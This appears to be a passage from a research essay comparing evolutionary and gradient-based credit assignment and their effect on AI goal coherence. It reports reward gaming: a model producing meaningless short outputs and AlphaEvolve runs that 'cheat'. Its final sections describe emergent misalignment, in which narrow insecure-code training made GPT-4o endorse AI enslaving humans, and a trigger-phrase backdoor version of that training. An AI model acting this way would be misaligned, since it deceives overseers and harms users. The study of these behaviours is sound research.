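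Long agent tasks bring AI training closer to lifetime feedback. With an outcome reward, a single score can cover an attempt of 500,000 tokens, and the model uses the same parameters to produce all of them. That is still far fewer than 240 million uses, but it is a much longer scored stretch than in pretraining, where each token has its own loss. If longer scored stretches favour general mechanisms, agent training should favour them more than pretraining does.

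Longer attempts also give rules more chances to clash. Suppose two of the coding assistant's rules each apply, independently, on one turn in 1,000. Both apply on the same turn only once in a million turns, but in an attempt of 64 turns, both apply at some point about once in 260 attempts. If the rule about deadlines skips a test on turn 5 and the rule about payments relies on that test on turn 50, the attempt fails, and the failure counts against both rules. Scores for separate turns could miss this clash, because each decision might look reasonable by itself.

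The drawback is the usual noise of outcome rewards, since the same penalty also applies to the other 62 turns. A value network can reduce this noise and still reflect the clash, provided that it predicts the result of the whole attempt. If it has learned that a payment system is coming, its estimate should fall when the assistant skips the test. So credit can be assigned turn by turn even when the goal it serves covers a long stretch of behaviour.

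An attempt still covers less than a life does. An animal has to find food, avoid predators and raise young with the same body and in the same hours, so its drives compete throughout its life. An agent's attempt usually contains a single task, however long, and rules for different tasks may never apply in the same attempt. The score also reflects only what happens before the attempt ends. Grefenstette makes a similar point that sharing out rewards at the end of an episode works only if the episode covers the period over which actions have their effects. In chess, that is probably a whole game. If a coding assistant leaves behind a program that passes its tests but is hard to maintain, the problems appear in later attempts and don't lower the score for the decisions that caused them.

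## Experiments that compare evolved and gradient-trained networks

Researchers can test whether coarse or fine feedback produces more internal unity by training networks on the same task with each kind of feedback and comparing their internal structure. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) does this with small networks that draw pictures. Other researchers have trained the same language models with gradient-based reinforcement learning and with evolution strategies, which score randomly altered copies of a network.

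### Two networks that draw the same skull

Each of the small networks produces a single picture. It takes the position of one pixel and outputs that pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel shows everything the network can do. Kumar and colleagues also made a picture for each neuron inside the network, colouring every pixel by how active the neuron was there, to show the neuron's whole function.

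The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures generated by neural networks. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents, and the site produced mutated offspring for the next round. The networks started small and grew, because mutations could add neurons and connections as well as change weights. The site set no target. Visitors followed whatever interested them and could continue from pictures others had published.

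One line of pictures led to a skull. The researchers rearranged the network that drew it into standard layers without changing what it computed. They replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. After 100,000 updates, each using all 65,536 pixels, it drew a skull that looked the same.

The two networks are very different inside. In the evolved network, symmetrical patterns appear in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the gradient-trained network, the 12 layers before the output contain irregular patterns, and symmetry appears only in the output.

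The researchers also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. Changing some weights in the evolved network opened the skull's mouth or made it wink, while changes to the gradient-trained network produced only meaningless distortions. In a network evolved to draw an apple, changing one weight swung the stem from side to side, but changing a single weight in its gradient-trained copy often altered the stem, body and colour together.

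Kumar and colleagues say that the gradient-trained networks have a fractured entangled representation. In a fractured network, several disconnected pieces handle one regularity, such as symmetry. In an entangled network, features that should vary separately, such as the stem and the colour, affect each other. A unified factored representation, by contrast, handles each regularity once and keeps independent features apart. The two skull networks are a real example of the problem with the two warehouse robots, which behaved identically in training but used different mechanisms.

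The result does not seem to depend on the unusual mix of neuron types in these networks, because networks built from a standard type were fractured too. Unity could also be spread across many neurons, and pictures of single neurons would not show it, so the researchers looked at combinations of neurons and changed many weights at once in random directions. The evolved skull still changed in orderly ways, while the gradient-trained one still fell apart.

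The evidence for language models is less direct, because nobody can display everything a language model does in one picture. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three trials out of three, but gave the wrong total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. GPT-4 does not make this mistake. It may have a single method for adding, or separate methods that cover more cases than GPT-3's did.

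### Whether the optimizer caused the difference

A person who picks a whole picture gives much coarser feedback than a gradient for every weight, so the skulls seem to support the argument that feedback on the whole system makes it more unified. But Picbreeder also had human choosers, growing networks and no fixed target, and any of these could explain the result. People tend to find symmetry attractive, so the symmetry may have come from their choices. The three pictures in the comparison were also notable finds among thousands, although an earlier study found that orderly structure was common on the site.

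Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, had already tested the same evolutionary algorithm with a target. They used six pictures from Picbreeder as targets and replaced the human choosers with a program that favoured pictures resembling the target. They ran the algorithm 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations of 150 networks each.

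| Target | Successful runs | Generations on Picbreeder | Generations with a target | Connections on Picbreeder | Connections with a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 1 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 11 | 12 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 1 | 12 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warped pattern | 0 | 5 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 0 | 90 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 0 | 74 | – | 57 | – |

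The figures for runs with a target are averages over the successful runs. When the researchers supplied the right network structure for the simple pattern and let evolution adjust only the weights, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, so the failures were not obviously due to the program's measure of resemblance.

Woolley and Stanley argue that searching for a target image rewards only changes that make the picture look more like the target, so the network adds a new piece for each part of the picture. The skull's ancestors on Picbreeder resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and a program searching for a skull would have discarded them. Symmetry appeared among these ancestors long before the skull did, and the later features built on it.

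This suggests that the fixed target contributed more to the disorder than gradient descent did, and Kumar and colleagues tentatively take the same view. But the experiment removed the human choosers at the same time as it added a target, so it cannot separate the effects of the two changes. It also measured the size of the networks rather than the symmetry of their neurons, and an algorithm that keeps adding connections tends to produce bigger networks in longer runs.

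Gradient descent reproduced the skull, which evolution with a target never did, but only in the layered version of the network. All three attempts on the original, sparser structure failed. In the layered network, finer credit assignment gave a nearly perfect fit without producing a unified mechanism, as the rival argument predicts. But training on a single fixed picture puts little pressure on a network to become unified. Separate mechanisms for the left and right sides never conflict if each draws its own pixels correctly, so training doesn't penalize their separation.

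*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) kept both the target and gradient descent but added a second term to the loss. A helper network compresses and then reconstructs the main network's internal activity, and the loss rises when the reconstruction is poor. This encourages regular patterns, because they are easier to compress. Networks trained this way to draw the Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more regular neurons.

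They also trained networks on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. These networks usually memorize the training problems long before they can solve new ones. In one run, the network memorized its training problems within 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve 99% of the new ones. Adding the helper's term to ordinary weight decay cut the typical number of steps by a factor of about 12. Gradient descent can therefore find more regular solutions when the loss rewards them, so computing a gradient for every parameter doesn't have to produce disorder.

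Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether unity matters once training continues in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. They started with unified and fractured networks that produced the same output. They then used gradient descent to train each network on a slightly different pattern for only part of its inputs, retrain it on the original pattern, and repeat the cycle many times. The unified networks lost much less accuracy on the inputs left out of this training. But gradient descent could also fracture a unified network if the new pattern differed too much from the original.

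One of their examples is a V-shaped graph with equal slopes on both sides. In a unified network, one weight can set both slopes, so training on the right side also changes the left side in an orderly way. This bears on premise 4, that unity gained in training persists outside it. But each cycle ends with the original pattern, so a network with two completely separate rules would also pass this test, because training one would not change the other. The forgetting is therefore better evidence of entanglement than of fracture. Large language models may be less entangled than these small networks. Sheppard and colleagues mention researcher Nick Cammarata's recent argument that networks are easier to understand than people had thought, although neurons with clear functions could still duplicate one another's functions.

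### How evolution strategies train a language model

Experiments with evolution strategies offer a cleaner comparison, because researchers can keep the same starting model and the same reward and change how training assigns credit. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used the method to train all the parameters of models with up to 8 billion of them. Each update has four steps:

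1. Make 30 copies of the model and add a small random number to every parameter of each copy.
2. Let each copy answer the training questions, and give it one overall score.
3. Subtract the average score from each copy's score and divide by the standard deviation. Call the result Z.
4. Average the random changes, weighting each copy's changes by its Z, and move the original model a small step in that direction.

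The two-weight network shows how this works. It starts with w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 2, and its score is the loss with a minus sign. Suppose four copies cover every combination of raising or lowering each weight by 0.1:

| Change in w1 | Change in w2 | Loss | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.27 | +1.21 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.37 | +0.74 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.67 | −0.74 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.77 | −1.21 |

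The weighted average raises w1 about four times as much as w2. Backpropagation gives the same ratio, although the weighted average uses only one score per copy for both weights. Real copies are less evenly balanced, so real updates are much noisier.

GRPO and evolution strategies both start from a single reward for each attempt, so they differ mainly in structural granularity. They also explore differently, since GRPO samples varied answers from one model while evolution strategies vary the model itself. Both methods start from a model pretrained by gradient descent, so these experiments compare only the last stage of training.

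### Why 30 copies are enough

With billions of parameters, nearly all of an update is noise. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified model in which the sideways movement is √((d − 1)/N) times the useful movement, where d is the number of parameters and N is the number of copies. For 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the sideways movement is about 15,000 times the useful movement. Training can still succeed because most sideways directions hardly affect the score, as Whitelam found for a simpler evolutionary algorithm.

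Dailey and colleagues also found that the original model can keep improving even when every altered copy is worse than it is. This happened for long stretches while they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles. With so many parameters, all the random changes have almost the same overall size, so they damage the copies by similar amounts. Subtracting the average score removes this shared damage, and the remaining differences show which directions are better.

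Suppose the original scores 80 points, the random changes lower every copy's score by 10 points, and movement along the useful direction typically adds or subtracts another point. Nearly all the copies then score between 68 and 72. At the researchers' settings, the averaged update is only about an eleventh as large as the change to each copy. Because damage grows with the square of the change's size, the original loses only about 0.08 points from the update. It gains 0.5 points because the update moves it half as far in the useful direction as a copy typically moves. Its score therefore rises to about 80.4, far above that of any copy.

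When Dailey and colleagues made the random changes smaller, some copies did beat the original, but training went more slowly because noise hid the differences between them. Following only the best of the 30 copies also worked less well than averaging. In natural selection, each generation descends from the altered organisms themselves, not from an undamaged original. Evolution strategies are therefore an imperfect model of natural selection, although their scoring is similarly coarse.

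Newer versions need fewer random numbers to make the copies. Changing a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns normally takes about 16.8 million random numbers, but the method in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) can build the changes from two lists of 4,096 numbers each. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate that at this size the method increases the variance of the update by only about 0.1%. They used methods of this kind on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

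### Accuracy, exploits and consistency

In the Countdown task, a model uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target number. Qiu and colleagues report that evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points across seven models. GRPO raised it by 21.4 points at best, and PPO by 17.9.

Later studies found much smaller differences between evolution strategies and GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared them on four tasks with two small models, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by three or four points. Qiu and colleagues had also tested both models on Countdown. GRPO brought the larger model to at most 14.8% in their study and 56.4% in the later one, while evolution strategies brought it to 37.3% and 53.0%. For the smaller model, GRPO's result rose from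 at most 14.5% to 37.6%, while that of evolution strategies fell from 16.8% to 15.2%. The large lead that Qiu and colleagues found was therefore probably due largely to a weak GRPO baseline. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) found evolution strategies slightly ahead on all four of its tasks after 300 updates. After 100 updates, they were ahead on three tasks and behind on chemistry questions.

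Adjusting each parameter separately thus gives no consistent accuracy advantage when the reward is a single score per attempt. This fits Thinking Machines' finding that a small number of added parameters can store what a network learns from such rewards.

Models trained with evolution strategies may be less likely to exploit flaws in the reward. Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give short answers, using a reward that depended only on length. Under GRPO, the model sometimes produced a few meaningless symbols unless training included a strong enough penalty for moving away from the original model. With evolution strategies, they saw no such exploit, even without a penalty.

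They suggest this is because evolution strategies improve the average score of many slightly altered copies of a model. An exploit that needs exact parameter values stops working in most of the copies, so it adds little to the average. They present the broader idea, that random changes to the parameters smooth out an uneven reward, as a hypothesis. The evidence on exploits comes from one model and one task.

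Other evolutionary systems often exploit flawed rewards. AlphaEvolve evolves computer programs, using a language model to write the mutations. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of its users, calls such exploits a frequent failure. They remained common even after an AI critic checked each task for known loopholes. One user recalled that often when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Scoring whole systems is therefore not enough to prevent exploits. If evolution strategies resist them, the random changes to the parameters are a more likely reason.

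Qiu and colleagues also found that results varied less between runs with evolution strategies than with GRPO. At similar average rewards of about 0.92 and 0.91, the standard deviation across four runs was 0.008 for evolution strategies and 0.038 for GRPO. Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in sequence, with three runs per method. The standard deviation of accuracy on the task just trained was 0.4 to 1.0 points with evolution strategies and 1.3 to 7.3 points with GRPO.

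Some of that difference probably came from the testing. Before any training, the model's maths score varied by 4.0 points across the GRPO runs, but by only 0.35 points across the others. Evolution strategies were also less consistent at preserving earlier learning. By the end of the sequence, the standard deviation of accuracy on the first task was 8.8 points for evolution strategies and 3.8 for GRPO.

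### Forgetting and drift

Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. With evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. The researchers didn't track any other abilities the model had before this training.

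Hoy and colleagues found more mixed results after training on four tasks. A general-knowledge score fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. The score on a test of following instructions instead rose by 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell by 1.3 with GRPO.

They also measured how far training shifted the probabilities of the model's outputs. On the first task, evolution strategies caused a smaller shift than GRPO, in line with Qiu and colleagues' findings. Over the whole sequence, however, evolution strategies shifted the probabilities on the other tasks 53% as much as on the trained task, compared with 23% for GRPO. The figure for evolution strategies varied widely between runs.

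The parameters differed much more. After four tasks, evolution strategies had moved them 94 times as far from their starting values as GRPO had. About 88% of them barely changed under GRPO, compared with about 2% under evolution strategies.

Hoy and colleagues explain this as a random walk. If the score did not depend on the parameters at all, the expected squared distance after T updates would be

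distance² = (step size)² × T × d / N

The formula gives a distance of about 87 for 100 updates of the 4-billion-parameter model, with a step size of 0.00075 and 30 copies. The measured distance was also 87, so nearly all the movement was noise. Theory predicts this drift for natural selection but not for gradient descent.

Most of the drift does not affect the trained tasks. Networks made by blending the two methods' parameters in various proportions did about as well as the originals. The drift can still damage abilities that the reward does not test, which may explain much of the forgetting.

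### Which findings concern goals

None of these experiments measured goal coherence. The skull network doesn't choose between outcomes, so it has no goals, however well organized its neurons are. Stable training is not evidence of coherent goals either, because a method could produce the same conflicting goals in every run.

The results on reward exploitation mainly concern the content of goals rather than their coherence. A model that produces meaningless symbols because they are short may be pursuing brevity with perfect consistency. Avoiding that exploit would make it better aligned but not more coherent.

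The results on drift are more relevant to premise 4, because they show what happens to behaviour that training does not score. Suppose developers gave the coding assistant further training only on arithmetic puzzles. Evolution strategies would randomly alter the parameters behind its rules for deadlines and payment systems, while GRPO would leave most of them nearly unchanged. Finer credit would then preserve whatever unity the assistant already had, along with any existing conflicts between the rules. The studies measured knowledge, skills and output probabilities, so they do not show whether a model's preferences drift in the same way.

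A direct test would be to train copies of one model, some with an evolutionary algorithm and others with gradient descent, on tasks where two learned rules sometimes conflict, and to vary how often they do. Researchers could then present new conflicts and check whether each model's choices fit a single ranking of outcomes.

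## How coherent gradient-trained models have proved to be

If the argument for unity is right, language models' choices should fit a single ranking of outcomes better than human choices do. The available evidence is indirect because it does not compare systems that differ only in credit assignment. The earliest evidence is a small survey of expert opinion.

### A survey of 14 scientists

Sohl-Dickstein carried out the survey for the 2023 "hot mess" essay. All 14 participants had a PhD or were working towards one, and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people, one of them from that first group, then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and the remaining six participants ranked them by coherence. Nobody did both rankings, and Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the participants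 the hypothesis.

Among living creatures, among organizations and among AI models, those ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. AI models also ranked far lower for coherence than living creatures of similar intelligence, the opposite of what the argument for unity predicts. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution may explain the gap, because extra intelligence persists under natural selection only when an animal uses it to raise its fitness.

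These rankings are opinions, and the six judges of coherence often disagreed widely. They were asked to consider several questions at once: how well a single utility function (a score for every outcome) explains an entity's behaviour, how consistent its goals are, and how well it avoids undermining itself. Someone with many interests that never clash might do badly on the first and well on the last. Sohl-Dickstein also points out that a crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone and seem less so only because people understand fewer of its actions. Even accurate rankings would not show the effect of credit assignment alone, since animals and language models also differ in structure, size and experience.

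### Consistent and random errors

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinion with measurement. They ran each model at least 30 times on every question and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how much the answers scatter around their average. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by error, the share of the error that is random.

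A single software test, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, shows how this works:

| Share of runs that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

In this simple case, incoherence equals the pass rate. Over many tests, a high figure means most of the model's failures are on tests it often passes, and a low figure means it fails the same tests nearly every time.

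The frontier models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all from summer 2025 or earlier. They answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed real software problems and responded to questions about AI safety. On every kind of task, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In an extreme case the researchers picked out, Sonnet 4 was asked about being disconnected and switched between the two answers on almost every attempt.

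Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check this, Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question. Accuracy was nearly the same, but the longer attempts had clearly more incoherent errors. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly lead to only a few of the answers, while a long one can lead to more. This property of the questions would make answers vary more in longer attempts, whatever model was answering. The correlation would remain, but the objection weakens the claim that long reasoning makes a model less coherent.

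Model size had mixed effects on coherence. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, so incoherence tended to rise, although this trend was noisy. In Google's Gemma 3 family, incoherence fell with size in four of the five difficulty groups and rose slightly in the hardest.

Setting a model to reason for longer slightly lowered incoherence for every frontier model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers from o4-mini lowered it more. Averaging ten answers cuts the variance to about a tenth and leaves the bias unchanged. This is less useful for agents, because they can't average away an action they have already taken, such as deleting a file.

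All the models learned by gradient descent, and the researchers did not vary how training assigned credit. Comparing model sizes within a family gives some evidence about the effect of scale, but none about the effect of coarser or finer feedback. No one seems to have published a repeat of these measurements on newer frontier models, which complete much longer tasks. Studies of newer models have mostly measured how consistent their choices are instead.

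### Nearly perfect models with high incoherence

The main objection to the measure is that it describes only the errors. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its total error is only about 0.001, but nearly all of it is variance, so its incoherence is almost exactly 1. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0. RobertM adds that a rock would also count as extremely coherent, although a rock has no correct answer against which to measure errors.

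Suppose a coding assistant weighs time against risk the same way in 999 tasks out of 1,000 and makes a random slip in the other one. Its goals are very coherent in the usual sense, even though its errors are almost wholly random. Consistent errors don't show that a model has a goal, either. A model may fail the same software test every time simply because it can't solve the problem.

In a comment on the critique, one of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The researcher added that the team had not studied whether the errors within a single attempt are related. The paper's conference abstract uses "incoherence", but the current version uses "error-incoherence". The measure is still useful because someone who relies on an agent needs to know whether its next failure will resemble the last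 one.

Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a system that moves from one state to the next, and only a vanishingly small share of all possible systems of this kind optimize a fixed goal. RobertM's critique quotes a reply by Claude Opus 4.5 that systems that produce grammatical English are also a vanishingly small share. Training reliably produces those because it does not pick systems at random. The rarity of optimizers is therefore weak evidence about whether training will produce one, which depends on whether it rewards consistent pursuit of a goal strongly enough.

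### Transformers that imitate an optimizer

In an experiment more closely related to credit assignment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to copy an optimizer as it searched for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables.

1. An ordinary optimizer produced 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each, always moving downhill by the same distance.
2. Transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters learned to predict each step from the current position, one digit at a time.
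3. In the test, each transformer took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points.
4. The researchers compared the final positions with the true lowest point.

The feedback was as fine-grained as in pretraining, with a separate loss for every digit. Larger transformers predicted the steps better and ended up closer to the lowest point. But as size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to sustain a long, coherent sequence of actions.

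A likely explanation is that training scored single predictions, each made from a position the real optimizer had reached, and never scored the end of a path the transformer had chosen itself. In the test, each prediction started where the previous one had left the transformer, so small mistakes accumulated. Dense feedback on single steps can therefore teach a system where to go before it teaches the system to get there reliably. A score for the final position would have penalized the accumulated drift, but the researchers did not train any transformers that way, so the experiment cannot show whether coarser feedback would have done better.

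The variance is also hard to interpret as changing goals. The transformers always picked their most probable digit, so the same starting point always led to the same path, and the variance came from differences between starting points. Suppose the lowest point is at 0, and a transformer moves toward it from both sides but always stops 0.1 short. It ends at −0.1 or +0.1, which average to 0, so its bias is 0 and its incoherence is 1, even though it moves toward the same target in the same way every time. RobertM makes a related objection about the smaller transformers, whose bias came from a lack of ability and not from a different aim.

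### Whether choices fit one ranking

A more direct test of goal coherence is to ask a model to choose between outcomes and check whether one ranking explains its choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 23 language models, using 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They presented pairs in both orders and combined the answers.

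Their statistical model gives each outcome x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for noise in the choices. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the parrot has an average value of 1, the alternative has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose the parrot 84% of the time.

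The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sampled triples, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their possible results. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time.

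Mazeika and colleagues also found some evidence of internal unity. A simple formula applied to a model's internal activity could predict how much the model valued an outcome, and the predictions were better for larger models. This suggests that the models represent the value of very different outcomes in a common form, but it doesn't prove that they use this representation to choose.

These results are the best evidence that gradient descent produces coherent preferences, but they don't isolate the cause. Larger models usually also have more training data and different post-training. Larger models also ranked outcomes more similarly to one another, which the researchers attribute to overlap in their pretraining text. If that text contains a fairly consistent ranking of outcomes, a model could acquire it by fitting the text closely.

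### Choices outside the original set

*Incoherent Values?* found much less coherence when it tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 100 seven-tier ladders of increasingly attractive statements. A model passes a comparison if moving up the ladder never makes it less likely to choose the ladder's statement over a fixed alternative. For example, win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75% and 90% fail because of the single dip from 50% to 48%.

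Averaged over 16 model configurations, the pass rate was 59.5%. The models could recognize the intended order, because they chose the higher tier 97.3% of the time when two tiers of one ladder competed directly. Size did not reliably help, as the GPT-5.4 family shows:

| Version | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
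| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning raised the pass rate by 17 to 33 percentage points in this family but lowered it for the open model GLM-4.5. Switching reasoning on appears to leave the parameters of these models unchanged. If so, credit assignment in training cannot explain the difference, and some of a model's coherence depends on how much it reasons before choosing.

The test is strict about small dips, but it would pass a model that rejected every tier of a ladder, since the model's win rates would form a flat line of zeros. The models look better on a softer measure, as a curve that never falls accounted for about 93% of the variation in their win rates. They responded to the tiers in broadly the right direction, with frequent local reversals.

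A version of GLM-4.5 with only pretraining had the lowest pass rate, 10.1%, compared with 79.5% for the fully trained version without reasoning. But the researchers scored the pretrained version from its exact probabilities, which reveal tiny dips, and the other models from their actual answers, which can hide them. The gap therefore doesn't establish that the finest feedback produces the least coherent values, or that later training repairs them. On the softer measure, the pretrained version did slightly better than the fully trained one.

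Differences between topics give a better clue to the cause of the incoherence. With reasoning on, models passed 89% of comparisons about life and species but only 39% of those about personal freedom. *Incoherent Values?* suggests that the models are reproducing disagreements in their training text. If so, more precise credit assignment would make them reproduce those disagreements more faithfully, as predicted by the argument that finer credit only improves the fit.

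### Several rankings in one model

Averaging can also make a model seem more coherent than it is. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness and not causing physical harm. Each model made 12 sets of choices, one for each combination of six severity levels and two orders of presentation, for a total of 60 sets.

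A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets of choices when the model had to follow it at least half the time for each pair, but only 8 when it had to follow it at least 90% of the time. If a model settled each of the 21 pairs by tossing a coin, a single ranking would fit all its choices about 0.24% of the time. The choices therefore had a great deal of structure, but it was unstable. Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or the way the choices violated one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok first ranked physical harm as the worst violation and then as the second least serious.

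When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking, with physical harm the worst and disloyalty the least serious. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of those from the individual sets. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over presentation order, so some of the coherence they found may come from averaging. However, Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off and read the models' preferences from the first token of each answer. Models that reason first might be more stable.

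A cycle can also arise from several rankings that are each consistent, as it did for the program that compared flats by rent, size and location. A model that followed one of those three rankings at random would show the same cycle, making each circular choice two-thirds of the time. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for such mixtures in seven open models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They had the models compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of atoms, and people whom a runaway car might hit.

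Chawla and colleagues first tested whether one ranking with equal noise for every item could explain the models' choices. Under such a ranking, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule too often for chance to explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. Mazeika and colleagues used a more flexible statistical model, in which some outcomes have noisier values than others, so choices can break the 80% rule without a change in the ranking. That model could not explain cycles, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, but Chawla and colleagues found those too. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

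Mixtures of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. On the runaway-car questions, the estimated number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The estimate for Gemma 4 on jokes was about 3.1, so a model can appear to follow one ranking on one subject and several on another.

Finding several rankings in a model doesn't necessarily mean that it has several sets of values. The same method found almost five rankings of city populations in OLMo 3 7B, although only one ranking is correct. The method may have been detecting different rules of thumb for guessing a city's size. Wasson and colleagues also found that mixtures of rankings fitted only 13 of their 60 sets. A mixture may still predict choices better than a single ranking, even if it doesn't describe them fully.

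Models can also be inconsistent about other people's preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models give numerical judgments of how much people would value particular flights, apartments and hotels. No single utility function could closely reproduce a model's judgments. This matters for agents that act on someone's behalf, but it is weaker evidence about a model's own goals.

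These studies of models' choices show that models trained with fine credit can still contradict themselves, so fine credit is not sufficient for coherence. None of the studies compares fine credit with coarse credit, so we can't tell from them whether coarser credit would have made the same models even less coherent.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that narrow training can cause, is the most striking evidence for shared internal structure. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. When asked eight selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The misaligned answers included harmful advice and statements that AI should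 enslave humans.

Training on insecure code also changed the models' answers in conversation, which suggests that coding and conversation depend on some of the same parameters. If separate rules governed the two, the conversation rules should have stayed the same. Gradient descent can make insecure code more likely by changing many specific coding habits, or by strengthening a general tendency to act like a malicious character. The general change affects every example at once, so its gradient can be much larger. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) supports this explanation. It identifies patterns of internal activity that control misaligned answers, the strongest of which corresponds to a "toxic persona".

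A shared mechanism like this could support premise 4, that unity gained in training persists outside training, because the mechanism carries changes into situations that training never included. It could also carry a good change, such as a careful way of weighing time against risk, from one kind of task to others.

But the same experiments may show that a model's goals are unstable. Training on a few thousand examples changed how GPT-4o answered questions about people and power, though about four in five of its answers to the chosen questions were still not misaligned. The OpenAI researchers restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. A model with one shared mechanism for switching between characters would have considerable internal unity but little goal coherence.

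The switch can also depend on context. In another version of the experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The model then gave misaligned answers to other questions almost only when the phrase was present, so in effect a broad change in its character depended on a single phrase.

These experiments separate the effect of data from that of credit assignment better than the studies of choice do. Betley and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on similar insecure code that the user had requested for a computer-security class, and the broad misalignment did not appear. The training method was the same, so the difference came from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. Researchers could test whether the spread of misalignment also depends on fine-grained credit assignment by using evolution strategies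 to train the same model on the original insecure code until it wrote such code as often as the gradient-trained model, then asking it the same unrelated questions.
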